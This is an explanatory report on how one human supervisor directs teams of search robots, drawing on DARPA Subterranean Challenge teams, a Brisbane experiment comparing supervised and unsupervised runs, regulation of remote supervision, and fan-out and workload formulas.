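| Robot | Autonomous (%) | Guided (%) | Direct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat (tracked) | 65.8 | 4.1 | 30.0 |
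| Bear (tracked) | 12.5 | 15.5 | 72.0 |
| Bluey (four legs) | 14.1 | 72.8 | 13.1 |
| Bingo (four legs) | 10.5 | 72.9 | 16.6 |

The guided figures are the best evidence that one person can redirect robots without driving them. Bluey and Bingo spent nearly three quarters of their time on work that the supervisor had influenced, and most of that time needed no further input from him. Bear was the exception and took a lot of driving. After the team lost contact with Bingo about 20 minutes in, the supervisor steered Bear by waypoint to carry the radio network deeper into the course. Chen and colleagues see the table as a sign of a high level of autonomy, which is fair for the three robots other than Bear.

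Later designers have still had a person say what needs doing and let the robots decide which of them does it. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a system in which mission control places points of interest on a map. Each robot works out how useful it would be at each point, based on its own legs, arms and sensors and on the intentions its teammates have broadcast, and then picks its next objective.

### Adding an order to the robot's own reasons

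Each of Team MARBLE's robots chose its own behaviour, without an auction, using a program called BOBCAT. BOBCAT treated an order from the supervisor as one more reason to choose a particular behaviour.

The program starts with yes-or-no checks, such as whether another robot's path comes within two metres or whether any message has arrived from the base in the past three seconds. The answers switch a set of weighted objectives on or off. For example, finding artifacts is always on, while reporting them comes on when enough finds are waiting. The robot can explore, go to a goal, stop, drop a relay or go home. The program scores each of these behaviours by adding up the weights of the active objectives it would serve, and the robot carries out the one with the highest total.

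The appendix to Biggie and colleagues' paper gives the formulas, which can be illustrated with invented weights of 1 for finding artifacts, 3 for reporting them and 10 for the supervisor's input. Suppose a robot has found three artifacts and just returned to the edge of radio range, but their pictures have not yet reached the base.

| Situation | Explore | Go to goal | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|
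| Nothing to report | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three unreported finds | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same, and the supervisor sets a goal for exploration | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, and the supervisor orders the robot to go there | 0 | 11 | 3 |

A supervisor can set a manual goal in two ways. If he only marks where the robot should explore next, his goal replaces the planner's choice and takes on the weight given to exploring, so the robot still goes home first to report. If he orders the robot to go to the goal, the weight given to his orders is added to the sum, and the robot turns round and heads for the goal.

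How much an order can override depends on that weight, which the engineers set in advance. In BOBCAT, the stop behaviour has a safety weight that applies when another robot is close. If this weight were 20, it would outweigh the order in the last row, and the robot would stand still until its teammate had passed. That is probably the right result when the supervisor's information about the scene is several seconds old. But it means that the supervisor's authority also depends on tuning, and engineers who set an order's weight too low would find out only when a robot failed to follow the order.

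Driving by joystick bypasses the comparison, because the stop behaviour halts only the robot's autonomous movement and the robot still accepts manual steering. Joystick control is therefore the strongest override, but it lacks this safeguard.

The supervisor could also intervene less directly by changing BOBCAT's settings to retune a robot during a mission, for instance by adjusting how long it could explore before reporting a find. The earlier version of the interface in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* also had an emergency stop and a command to reset the map a robot used for planning. Resetting the map helps when the robot's reasoning is sound but its map is wrong.

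MARBLE's supervisor used little of this in the final. Once the robots were inside, he drove them by joystick five times, for a total of about 18 minutes, and two of those interventions led to eight of the team's 18 points. Otherwise he only told one robot to drop two relays and called another home three times. He never sent a robot to a waypoint. MARBLE's robots either ran by themselves or had a person driving them, whereas two of CSIRO's four ground robots spent most of the run under a level of control between these two.

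### A schedule for the supervisor

Besides directing where the robots go, a supervisor has to start each robot, check its sensors, load its software and send it in. Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used to have a crew member read from a paper checklist and tell the supervisor what to do next. DARPA then cut the staff allowed in the staging area from ten to five, and the team wrote a software assistant called Copilot to do that crew member's job.

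The first Copilot was a partial success. According to *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, the supervisor no longer had to remember the tasks, but still had to start most of them, carry out parts by hand and confirm that they had worked. The supervisor also had to attend to the program itself. To reduce the workload "and not just shift" it, the team automated more of the steps for the final.

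The new version treats a mission as a scheduling problem. Each task has a duration, an earliest start, a latest end and a list of tasks that must come first. A mission with four robots has about 60 tasks during set-up and launch. Copilot draws up a new plan about every 1.5 seconds, and also whenever a task runs late or the supervisor changes strategy. If no plan meets all the deadlines, it loosens some of them, for example by letting the set-up of one robot run into the time for exploration. In critical cases it notifies the supervisor, who may prefer to leave a robot behind.

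Copilot checks that the conditions for a task hold before running it, and checks the result afterwards. If a task fails, Copilot retries it several times before reporting the failure. The supervisor can then look for the fault or order another attempt. Some decisions remain with the supervisor. For instance, a robot drives into the cave automatically, but only after the supervisor approves.

*An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the team's later account of its system, reports that CoSTAR could send in six robots at less than a minute each when all went well. The team came fifth in the final with 13 points. That result is only weak evidence against Copilot, because a score depends on much besides the schedule, but the launch times are not evidence that Copilot helped the search. They show that software can take over a large share of a supervisor's routine work, but not what the supervisor does with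 the time saved.

### When the radio link fails

All these orders travel by radio, which often fails underground. Joystick steering stops working as soon as the link drops. CSIRO's software does not store steering commands for later delivery, because a command to turn left is useless ten seconds late. MARBLE's supervisor spent 200 seconds trying to drive a robot down some stairs beside a subway platform, but had to give up because the link kept dropping.

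Once an order has changed a robot's task list, it can still guide the robot after contact with the supervisor is lost. In the preliminary runs, two of CSIRO's four-legged robots had fallen on railway tracks while out of contact. In the final, the supervisor set waypoints and gave the area around the tracks a low priority to steer Bluey away from them. Bluey then left radio range, and the supervisor could not intervene until it came back into contact about 30 minutes into the run. By then it had climbed to the platform and explored it, and it was still on its feet.

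Orders given after a robot has gone out of range can't reach it until it is back in contact, and in the meantime the team can end up with two plans. If the supervisor reassigns that robot's task to a teammate, both robots will work on it, because the first has not received the order. When they meet again, they compare task lists, and the robot with the lower bid drops the task. Hudson and colleagues mention more awkward cases, such as when only one robot has recorded that a task is finished. They found that many of these difficulties did not matter much in practice, because robots competing for the same task are usually close enough to communicate.

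Since supervisors cannot recall a robot that is out of contact, teams decide in advance when it should come back. CSIRO's supervisor could set how long each robot might work out of contact, and a curfew near the end of the mission by which it had to bring its data back. He could let robots go deep early on and shorten their time out of contact later.

MARBLE's robots handled the loss of contact through the same weights as their other decisions. After three seconds without a message from the base, the objective of staying in contact added its weight to going home. After ten seconds, a robot that still carried a relay had a further reason to turn back, presumably so that it could drop the relay where the signal still reached. Whether it turned back depended on how these weights compared with the weight for finding artifacts.

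Under CoSTAR's rule, a robot with too much unsent data stopped exploring and went to a place where it or a teammate had measured a strong signal, at least 20 decibels above the noise. It left as soon as the backlog fell below 200 kilobytes. If the backlog had not shrunk after 60 seconds, the robot moved to another strong spot nearer the base. The supervisor could change the robot's plan during each visit, but the visit might be very short, because the robot left once enough data had arrived, whether or not anyone had looked at it.

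To use that chance, the supervisor has to notice that the robot has reconnected. CSIRO's interface had no signal for this, but it did give spoken warnings about faults. Warnings that a robot couldn't send while out of contact played when it reconnected, so the supervisor learned to treat a burst of old warnings as a sign that a robot was back. Chen and colleagues recommend a dedicated alert for reconnection.

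### Handing control back

An override also has to end, and remembering to end it adds to the supervisor's work. CSIRO's single tasks end on their own when the robot reaches the spot or drops the relay. The task then disappears from the list and the next one takes its place. But a priority region keeps drawing robots to an area after the reason for creating it has passed. This is useful while a robot is out of contact, but a nuisance if the supervisor has forgotten about the region.

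BOBCAT gives weight to the supervisor's input only while an order is active. Afterwards, the robot goes back to acting on its own objectives, as one did in the final after the supervisor had steered it out of the fog.

Once a supervisor has driven a robot through a difficult spot, the robot may also be able to get through it again on its own. MARBLE's planner would not take one of the four-legged robots through a narrow part of the cave, so the supervisor drove it through. The robot later came back out through the same gap by itself. Biggie and colleagues do not explain why it could. Perhaps driving through had given it a better map of the gap or a route it could reuse. One success is weak evidence, but if this happens often, a few minutes of driving can open a passage for the rest of the mission.

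Sometimes the robot hands control to the supervisor. CoSTAR's software detected a stuck robot by comparing its commanded speed with its measured speed. The software first reset the planner, in case the problem was only in its calculations, and then tried set movements such as a wiggle. If nothing worked, the robot notified the supervisor and waited for instructions. Fallen robots followed a similar routine, with a fixed number of attempts to get up. This saves the supervisor from watching for such problems, but a waiting robot does nothing useful until somebody answers.

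### What the law asks of an override

The law deals more with stopping a machine than with redirecting it. Tsipursky's wish for defined limits on what a remote helper may do has a parallel in EU Regulation 2023/1230. The regulation covers machinery such as autonomous farm and construction vehicles and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III requires autonomous mobile machines to have a "supervisory function" where relevant.

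The supervisory function must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that call for intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine, or to move the machine to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are allowed only if the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through a device such as a camera, and the machine's protective equipment is working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

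The Subterranean Challenge teams worked in almost the opposite way. Their supervisors could set a priority region or a new exploration goal, which goes well beyond stopping, starting and moving to safety. A robot that spent ten minutes out of radio range was also operating without any supervisory function. It is uncertain how regulators would treat a search robot, because "where relevant" is open to interpretation. But the regulation was clearly written for machines whose working area is known in advance and for which halting is nearly always acceptable. In a collapsed mine, a robot that halted whenever it lost its link would seldom get far enough to find anyone.

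On public roads, the people who most urgently need to override a machine often do not work for the company that runs it. Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has required companies since 2026 to get state authorisation before they run driverless vehicles commercially. A company must give the state a plan that explains how police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers can tell whether a vehicle is driving itself, reach a support specialist while the vehicle is in service, and remove it safely from the road. The vehicle must also be able to bring itself to a safe stop if its driving system fails.

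A robotaxi that makes a safe stop across a fire crew's path blocks the crew. Under the plan, the crew can either move the car themselves or contact the company's specialist, who has to understand the scene remotely before acting.

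## How much better does a team perform with a supervisor?

Adding a supervisor can double the number of objects a robot team finds, or make no difference. On the Brisbane courses, CSIRO's robots found about 14% more objects with a supervisor, mostly because the unsupervised robots got stuck in a single run. In the 2021 Subterranean Challenge final, two interventions by MARBLE's supervisor led to eight of the team's 18 points.

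### Four hours in a cave

Before the Brisbane trials, Robinson and colleagues replayed the logs of an earlier exercise to see how often the supervisors had intervened and what effect this had. CSIRO's team had staged the exercise in natural caves at Chillagoe in Queensland after the pandemic stopped DARPA's cave round. The team made four one-hour runs, with 44 objects to find in all.

The supervisors had intervened very little. Over the four hours, they drove robots by joystick for 8.65 minutes, or 3.6% of the time, to get them to explore new areas. The robots found four objects in each run, 16 in all. Redirecting the robots led to two of these finds, and supervisors identified two objects themselves by inspecting the map. At most a quarter of the finds therefore needed a person to do more than check the robots' reports.

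Robinson and colleagues thought this meant the robots might manage the search on their own. The recordings could not show whether they would, because every run had a supervisor. Losing a quarter of the finds would be a substantial loss, and the teams had also missed 28 of the 44 objects, some of which a more active supervisor might have found. The researchers therefore designed an experiment to compare the same robots with and without a supervisor.

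### Twelve runs in Brisbane

On each of the experiment's three days, staff rearranged fences, barriers and barrels at CSIRO's site to make a new course and hid 16 objects on it. Two expert supervisors then each supervised two half-hour runs. In the first run the supervisor could intervene however he liked, while in the second he could only confirm or reject the objects the robots reported. Most runs used two large tracked robots and a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. One pair of runs also used a second Spot. An observer with an emergency stop followed each robot.

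The table gives the results for the six runs in each condition. Times are averages in minutes and seconds.

| Measure | With supervisor | Without supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found in time (of 96) | 90 | 79 |
| Ground covered (m²) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Distance travelled by all robots (m) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Safety incidents | 2 | 3 |
| Time until a robot detected the first object | 2:24 | 3:02 |
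| From detection until the supervisor looked at it | 1:43 | 1:08 |
| From looking at it until submitting it | 1:41 | 0:31 |

Robinson and colleagues report 81 objects for the unsupervised runs, but their run-by-run results show that two of these came too late to count. In one run, a robot photographed a rope 31 seconds before the end, but the supervisor didn't look at the picture until 43 seconds after the end. A robot detected the other object, a helmet, after time was up. Leaving out both gives 79, though excluding the rope is debatable because only the supervisor's check was late.

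The published percentages need a similar adjustment, because Robinson and colleagues divide each difference by the average of the two conditions. They report that supervised teams found 10.5% more objects, covered 10.6% more ground and travelled 12.7% further. Measured against the unsupervised runs, which is the more usual comparison, supervised teams covered 11% more ground and travelled 14% further. They found 11% more objects including the late ones, or 14% more excluding them.

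The supervised runs had two safety incidents and the unsupervised runs had three, a difference that could easily be chance. In the supervised runs, an observer stopped a robot that was trying to climb a steep ramp, and another robot fell into a ditch. In the unsupervised runs, one robot got caught on equipment, one fell over, and one pulled on a temporary fence. Robinson and colleagues report one incident per 563 minutes of robot time with a supervisor and one per 371 minutes without. However, the robots in each condition ran for only about 570 minutes in total, so the correct intervals are roughly half as long.

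### Six pairs of runs

The gain was spread unevenly, which the totals don't show. Each row of the next table compares two runs by the same supervisor on the same course. The halfway columns show the number of objects that the robots detected in the first 15 minutes and the team eventually reported.

| Course and supervisor | Halfway, with | Halfway, without | End, with | End, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
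| Course 1, supervisor A | 13 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, supervisor B | 12 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, supervisor A | 8 | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, supervisor B | 9 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, supervisor A | 8 | 6 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, supervisor B | 7 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 57 | 49 | 90 | 79 |

Three of the six pairs tied, and the supervised team did better in the other three. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, because three unequal pairs would all favour supervision one time in eight even if it made no difference. Supervisor A's pair on course 2 accounted for seven of the 11 extra objects, and without it the supervised team would lead by only 76 to 72. Counting the two late objects would turn supervisor B's tie on course 2 into a win for the unsupervised robots, by 16 objects to 14.

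At the halfway point, the supervised teams were ahead in four pairs and behind in one. In most of these pairs, the unsupervised robots caught up or nearly did in the second half. On course 1, for example, supervisor A's team detected its fifteenth object after 18 and a half minutes with his help and after just over 27 minutes without it. The supervisors also noticed the robots catching up, and one said that he could have saved time but that the robots "eventually" got round to the places he would have sent them.

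The large losses came when the unsupervised robots stopped making progress. In the course 1 comparison with supervisor B, the unsupervised team led by 13 objects to 12 at halfway. It had found its thirteenth object after 13 minutes and 23 seconds, and found nothing in the remaining 16 and a half minutes. The supervised team found four more objects in the second half. The supervisor said some of the unsupervised robots "weren't really all that productive".

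### The narrow gap on course 2

The seven-object difference on course 2 arose in much the same way. The two runs were close for the first 12 and a half minutes, by which time the supervised team had detected seven objects and the unsupervised team six. The supervised team then found seven more, while the unsupervised team found one more, after 25 minutes.

In this run, a robot stopped just beyond a narrow gap with part of the course still ahead, and the supervisor could not intervene. He would also have placed a waypoint at the far end of a narrow zigzag corridor leading into the tunnel. A few seconds of his attention might therefore have gained the team several more objects.

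The run had another problem besides the gap. One of the tracked robots pulled plastic fence netting into its tracks, and an observer stopped it for about the last seven minutes. A supervisor might have steered it away from the fence, but might have been looking at another robot at the time.

Supervisor B's unsupervised run is a reason for caution about this case. His robots searched the same course with the same software and no help, and they found 14 objects. He was pleased that they got into the tight spaces on their own. Two unsupervised runs on one course therefore differed by seven objects, as much as supervisor A's two runs did. Small differences in where a robot turns can decide whether it gets stuck, so one pair of runs is not enough to tell how much of the gap between supervisor A's runs was due to the supervisor.

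The supervised teams were notably more consistent, finding 14 to 16 objects in every run, while the unsupervised teams found 7 to 16. If this pattern held over many more runs, the main benefit of a supervisor would be protection against a bad run. That may matter more than a slightly higher average to a rescue service, which gets only one attempt at a real search.

Supervision did not prevent every oversight. Near the end of his supervised run on course 2, supervisor A realised he had missed a whole branch of the course. He sent a robot there, decided it was going too slowly, and drove it by joystick as fast as he could. Time ran out before he had searched the whole branch, and he suspected that the two objects his team had not found were there.

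### Finding sooner and reporting later

The supervised robots detected their first object sooner in all six pairs. The lead was only three or four seconds in the two pairs on the last course, but more than two minutes in one of the others. However, a detection is useful only after a person has looked at it, and supervisors who were also directing robots took longer to look.

Each Brisbane course had one mannequin standing in for a survivor, and the robots detected it in every run. They took 3 minutes and 12 seconds on average with a supervisor directing them, and 4 minutes and 7 seconds without. This lead of almost a minute had disappeared by the time a person knew about the survivor, since the supervisor looked at the picture after 6 minutes and 13 seconds in the supervised runs and after 5 minutes and 56 seconds in the others.

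The average includes one very long wait. In the first run of the experiment, a robot photographed the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the supervisor didn't look at the picture until more than ten minutes later and submitted it after nearly 14 minutes. When the robots searched the same course without his help, they took over four minutes to find the mannequin, but he submitted the picture after less than eight.

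Using the joystick makes such delays worse. "As soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else," one supervisor said after his run on course 2. A robot in that run photographed a drill after about 12 minutes. He looked at the picture almost six minutes later and submitted it with less than three minutes left. The drill still counted, because a report earned the same credit in the last minute as in the first.

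The experiment probably exaggerates the difference in delay between the two conditions. Supervisors always did the unsupervised run second, when they had already seen most of the objects on that course and could recognise them quickly. Robinson and colleagues also point out that nobody had asked the supervisors to report as fast as possible. Even so, the supervised team needs to report quickly to gain anything from finding a survivor sooner. The researchers suggest that a supervisor might direct fewer robots, or stop directing them to respond faster to what they find.

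### What the supervisors did

The supervisors steered very little by hand. On average, they used the joystick for 2 minutes and 3 seconds of each half-hour run, or 6.8% of the time, and in at least one run they did not use it at all. Robinson and colleagues instead give 7.6% of mission time in one place and put teleoperation at 1.25% in another, but all three percentages are small.

Directed autonomy took up 70% of the time and full autonomy 12%. Just a few orders may account for the 70%. After one run, a supervisor said he had given "a couple of hints where to go" and doubted they had been necessary.

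Supervisors intervened most often to save time. The robots would have reached many places by themselves, but only after working through the tasks they ranked higher. They also spent time planning, and their software made them drive more slowly the further they were from their planned path. A supervisor with a joystick could skip the planning and drive at full speed. When robots moved slowly because they were close to obstacles, one supervisor briefly drove them into the open.

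Supervisors also intervened because of what they knew about the robots or the course. They preferred to send Spots into the tunnel because they expected side branches and corners that suited legged robots. They kept robots out of a children's playground on the site once one robot had searched it, because the ground was dangerous. One supervisor liked to send a second robot after the first in case the first broke down. He then watched a single Spot clear the whole tunnel unaided, although he noted that nobody could have done anything if it had failed.

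Some interventions had more to do with the supervisor than with the robots. One supervisor admitted that trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood than the day before, and that he had felt more need, or at least more of a wish, to intervene. The other said he switched to the joystick out of "panic" and because he knew there were still objects to find.

Watching the unsupervised runs changed the supervisors' minds about how much help the robots needed. One had expected the robots' choice of route to leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly. He concluded that he should leave them alone "unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". These supervisors had experience of about 100 runs, so newer ones may be even more likely to intervene unnecessarily.

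*I call shotgun!* reports an earlier trial in which more than 100 novices searched for objects with a robot that could share the driving. The novices did better assisting the robot as it drove than driving with its help. They did best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions. This agrees with what the Brisbane experts came to believe, but the trial compared ways of sharing control, so it does not show how the robot would have done alone.

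Even light supervision took effort. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, the supervisors rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly, even in an experiment where supervised teams found 11 more objects.

The results on frustration are less clear. Robinson and colleagues say in their discussion that it rose with supervision, but they do not list it among the significant differences. One supervisor found the unsupervised run less stressful but more frustrating, because he "wanted to help the robots" but was not allowed to. All the ratings come from two people, who each knew which condition he was in. The observers on the course also made supervising less demanding. The same supervisor said he did not concentrate much on the robots' safety because he knew people were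 watching them, which nobody would be doing in a real mine.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The experiment measured only what a supervisor adds by directing the robots. Even in the runs that Robinson and colleagues call autonomous, a supervisor drove the robots to the starting point and removed false alarms from their reports. Staff had also set out the radio relays beforehand, because the software could not decide where to drop them. With no human help at all, a team would have fallen well short of these 79 objects.

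However, part of the supervised teams' advantage came from correcting reports rather than directing robots. When the supervisor could intervene, he could also correct an object's type or position before submitting it. In the unsupervised runs he could only accept or reject each report as it stood. After the first run, supervisor A said that the positions of two objects had seemed slightly wrong and that he had worked out at least one of them from the map. Under the rules of the second run, he would have had to give up that point.

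The supervisors had trained at a similar site and had some idea of where objects might be hidden. The robots probably had an advantage too, since their engineers had spent years improving them for courses of this kind. An unfamiliar place would make the task harder for both, and the experiment does not show whose performance would drop more.

The courses may also have been too easy to show the full value of a supervisor. A team could find at most 16 objects, and unsupervised robots found at least 13 in five of their six runs, which left little for a supervisor to add. In the 2021 final, no team found more than 23 of the 40 objects, so a supervisor had far more room to improve the result.

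### Fourteen minutes in the final

The teams' scores in the final do not show how much supervision helped, because the teams differed in too many other ways. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues note in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* that Coordinated Robotics' robots got through narrow areas by following walls or with the supervisor driving them. That team scored two points, but it was also self-funded, while DARPA funded the top-placed teams. It is more useful to compare one team's performance before and after its supervisor stepped in.

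MARBLE's records can be used to estimate how much its supervisor helped. Biggie and colleagues list the supervisor's five joystick interventions after the robots had entered the course, along with every report the team submitted. Two of the interventions affected the score. Together they took 14 of the 60 minutes.

The first began three minutes into the run, when a Spot did not enter a narrow passage in the cave section. The supervisor spent four minutes driving it through into a small cavern beyond. This led to two points, because he spotted a rope in the live video on the way and, near the end of the mission, found a helmet in stored pictures from the cavern. The robot's detector had missed both objects.

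The second intervention started at about 22 minutes, when the team had six points and its map had almost stopped growing. The supervisor drove the other Spot through fog in the tunnel section for almost ten minutes and then let it explore. This intervention led to six more points, all before the 39th minute. The supervisor reported two of the objects from the video, and the robot reported the other four itself. (One of the paper's tables gives six points to the cave intervention and two to the fog, but the list of individual reports shows two for the cave and six for the fog.) The robot slipped on a rock and fell less than a minute after the team scored the last of the six points.

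The remaining three interventions brought no points. One was the failed attempt to get down the stairs. The other two, which took less than half a minute each, turned back robots that were heading for the exit.

Without the eight points that followed from the cave and the fog, MARBLE would have scored ten and finished fifth instead of third. That assumes the two robots would have found nothing else in the meantime, which is reasonable for the robot at the fog, since it had few other places left to explore, but less certain for the one at the cave passage, which had most of the hour left.

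A stricter count comes closer to the conditions of the unsupervised runs in Brisbane, where the supervisor could only accept or reject reports. Seven of MARBLE's 18 points came from robots' own reports that did not depend on the cave or fog interventions. An eighth point came from a survivor that the supervisor reported from the video, but it would have counted anyway because two robots later located the survivor accurately. MARBLE's robots would therefore have kept eight of 18 points, or 44%, while the Brisbane robots kept 79 of 90 objects, or 88%.

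Driving may also have added to the workload that made the supervisor miss three other objects. Even if the two successful interventions caused all three misses, they would still have gained the team five points overall.

A simulation gives some further support. In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman compared the real run with one in DARPA's simulator, where the robots searched a model of the same course without a supervisor. The simulated robots explored about as much of the urban section as the real ones, but the real team explored substantially more of the tunnel and cave sections, which contained the fog and the narrow passage. One simulated run is weak evidence, and simulated robots may fail for reasons that real ones do not. But the difference appeared in the two sections where the supervisor had made his successful interventions.

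### Why the robots had held back

The robots could physically pass both obstacles, but their tuned settings had kept them from trying. Biggie and Heckman attribute the trouble in the cave to the wide obstacle margin the engineers had chosen to prevent falls.

The two accounts of the fog differ. Biggie and colleagues write that the robot could not plan a path through it. According to Biggie and Heckman, the planner did find paths through the fog, but scored them too low to choose one because it predicted that they would reveal too little new space. The robot's localisation and mapping worked well enough in the fog once the supervisor had taken the robot in.

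Either setting would have been easy to change, but it was hard to know when to change it. The cave passage began near the start of a corridor, which suggested there was more to explore beyond it, and narrow passages in caves often open into larger spaces. The supervisor could use such knowledge, but MARBLE's software could not represent it. Biggie and Heckman doubt that engineers could solve this by writing more rules, given the number of possible combinations. They suggest giving robots more information about the kind of place they are in, and training them to explore by trial and error.

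The decision about the fog also depended on the state of the whole mission. The robot might have lost track of its position and been of no further use, but it had little else to do, and the other three could carry on without it. Early in the mission, with plenty of clear passages still open, the risk would not have been worth taking. A fixed rule based only on the fog would have been wrong in one of these two cases, because the fog would have been the same in both.

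### When a supervisor adds much and when little

In both Brisbane and the final, the supervisor helped most when robots were stuck at a place they could physically get past, with a large unexplored area beyond it. The two pairs in which the unsupervised robots stopped finding objects account for ten of the 11 objects gained in Brisbane. MARBLE's two useful interventions brought an average of four objects each. How hard the obstacle was to pass seems to have mattered less than how much lay behind it. The gap in Brisbane needed perhaps a few seconds of steering and the fog needed ten minutes, but six or seven objects lay beyond each.

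A supervisor added little on courses where the robots could reach everything by several routes and had time to do so. Course 3 in Brisbane was like this, and one supervisor found few moments in the unsupervised run when he would have been faster. Directing robots there may even have been a disadvantage, since it took effort and delayed the reports. If the runs had lasted only 15 minutes, however, the supervised teams would have been ahead on that course too, by 15 objects to 13. Sending robots to the right place first helps more when the search is shorter.

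A supervisor who wants to step in only when it helps therefore has to distinguish a stuck robot from a slow one. From the base, the two can look the same for several minutes. On course 2, the unsupervised robots went almost 13 minutes without finding a new object, and they were in fact stuck. On course 3, one unsupervised team went more than four minutes without a find and then found all the remaining objects. Stepping in after four minutes would have helped the first team early but interrupted the second unnecessarily.

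## How many robots can one person supervise, and at what workload?

Team MARBLE sent only four robots into the 2021 final so that one supervisor could keep track of them. Two months later, at the US Army's Fort Campbell, one person sent out 103 small drones and ground vehicles, some of them simulated, in a two-hour session. How many robots a person can supervise depends mainly on how long a robot works well without attention, how long it takes to help one, and how often several need help at once.

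### From neglect time to fan-out

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, illustrate it with a simple robot that drives in whatever compass direction a person gives it and stops at the first obstacle. It makes good progress until it meets a tree or reaches the point where it should have turned. Averaged over many trips, its performance falls as the time since the person last attended to it increases. Its neglect time is how long that average takes to fall to the lowest level the person will accept.

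Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get the robot working again. While one robot works through its neglect time, the supervisor is free to help others, and the number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first robot gives the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise effectively:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for 7 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 7 / 1 + 1 = 8. The supervisor spends a minute on each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as its 7 minutes run out. A robot that someone drives by joystick has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1.

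A higher fan-out doesn't always mean the team gets more done. Suppose the engineers halve the robots' speed. Each robot now takes 14 minutes to reach its next obstacle, and the fan-out rises from 8 to 15. But one of the 15 is always getting help while the other 14 move at half speed, so the team covers the same amount of ground as the team of eight, which had seven robots moving at full speed.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that neglect time also gets shorter as obstacles get denser, and when people step in before they need to because they don't trust a robot. A team's fan-out can therefore fall in the middle of a mission, for example when the robots move from a smooth tunnel into a cave.

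### Robots that wait for attention

The formula assumes that help begins the moment a robot needs it. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated vehicles, and her colleagues added the time that robots spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 45 seconds for its minute of help, the fan-out falls from 8 to 7 / 1.75 + 1 = 5.

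A robot may wait because the supervisor is still working out what has happened to it, is busy with another robot, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. The formula treats all three alike, which is too strict for a robot in a queue. If the supervisor spends the 45 seconds working out what has happened to a robot, no other robot gets help in the meantime, so each robot takes up 1 minute and 45 seconds of the supervisor's time. But if the supervisor spends them helping another robot, the formula counts that time twice. Eight robots that each queue for 45 seconds per cycle would all still get their minute of help, and would spend about 9% of their time waiting. Whether one person should supervise five robots or eight then depends on how much an idle robot matters.

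The biggest problem may be that supervisors don't notice when a robot needs attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Paul Mitchell simulated one person controlling several uncrewed aircraft. Accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could control by up to 67%. Most of that waiting came from the operator's loss of situation awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what each aircraft is doing and will need next.

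### What it takes to switch between robots

Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. An observer can clearly see only the last part.

They therefore suggest measuring fan-out first and using it to calculate how long helping a robot takes. An experimenter gives a person more robots than they can handle, counts at regular intervals how many are working acceptably, and takes the average as the fan-out. If robots with a neglect time of 7 minutes give an average of five, the formula gives a total of 7 / (5 − 1) = 1.75 minutes for helping one. If the visible part takes only a minute, the supervisor or the robot is losing the other 45 seconds elsewhere.

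Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of understanding a robot's situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. A supervisor who switches to a robot's front camera sees what is ahead of it, but has to remember or look up what is behind it and to the sides. In a mixed team, the supervisor also has to recall what that robot can do, such as whether it can climb the stairs ahead. A map that shows the robot's surroundings and recent track saves some of that effort.

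Choosing the next robot takes longer as the team grows. Suppose the supervisor in the example needs one minute to help a robot, plus five seconds to glance at each of the others. The interaction time then grows with the team, and the fan-out falls from eight to just under six.

A computer can choose which robot the supervisor looks at next, but it may choose badly. If it presents each robot in turn, a robot in trouble may wait while the supervisor looks at several that are fine. If it presents the robot that has made the least progress, it may keep presenting one with a broken wheel that the supervisor would do better to abandon. The supervisor also loses some situation awareness by not choosing the robot, and has to work out why the computer presented it.

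### When many robots need help at once

Fan-out is an average, so it doesn't show how long robots wait when many need help at once. Suppose 20 robots each need 30 seconds of help twice an hour. Together they take up 20 minutes per hour, a third of one person's time. But if all 20 stop at once, the last one waits nine and a half minutes while the operator helps the other 19.

How likely such a pile-up is depends on whether the robots' troubles are connected. If requests arrive at random and each takes a time s to answer, a standard result from the study of queues gives

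average wait = s × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of the supervisor's time that the requests take up. The table compares this with the case where every robot stops together.

| Robots | Share of supervisor's time | Average wait, requests at random | Longest wait, all stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 7.5 seconds | 9 min 30 s |
| 40 | 67% | 30 seconds | 19 min 30 s |
| 54 | 90% | 2 min 15 s | 26 min 30 s |

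The fan-out formula gives a limit of 60 of these robots per supervisor. Waits become long well before that number, even when requests arrive at random, because the supervisor has too little spare time to catch up after a busy spell. With 20 robots, requests that arrive at random cause almost no delay, and the danger comes entirely from events that affect many robots at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

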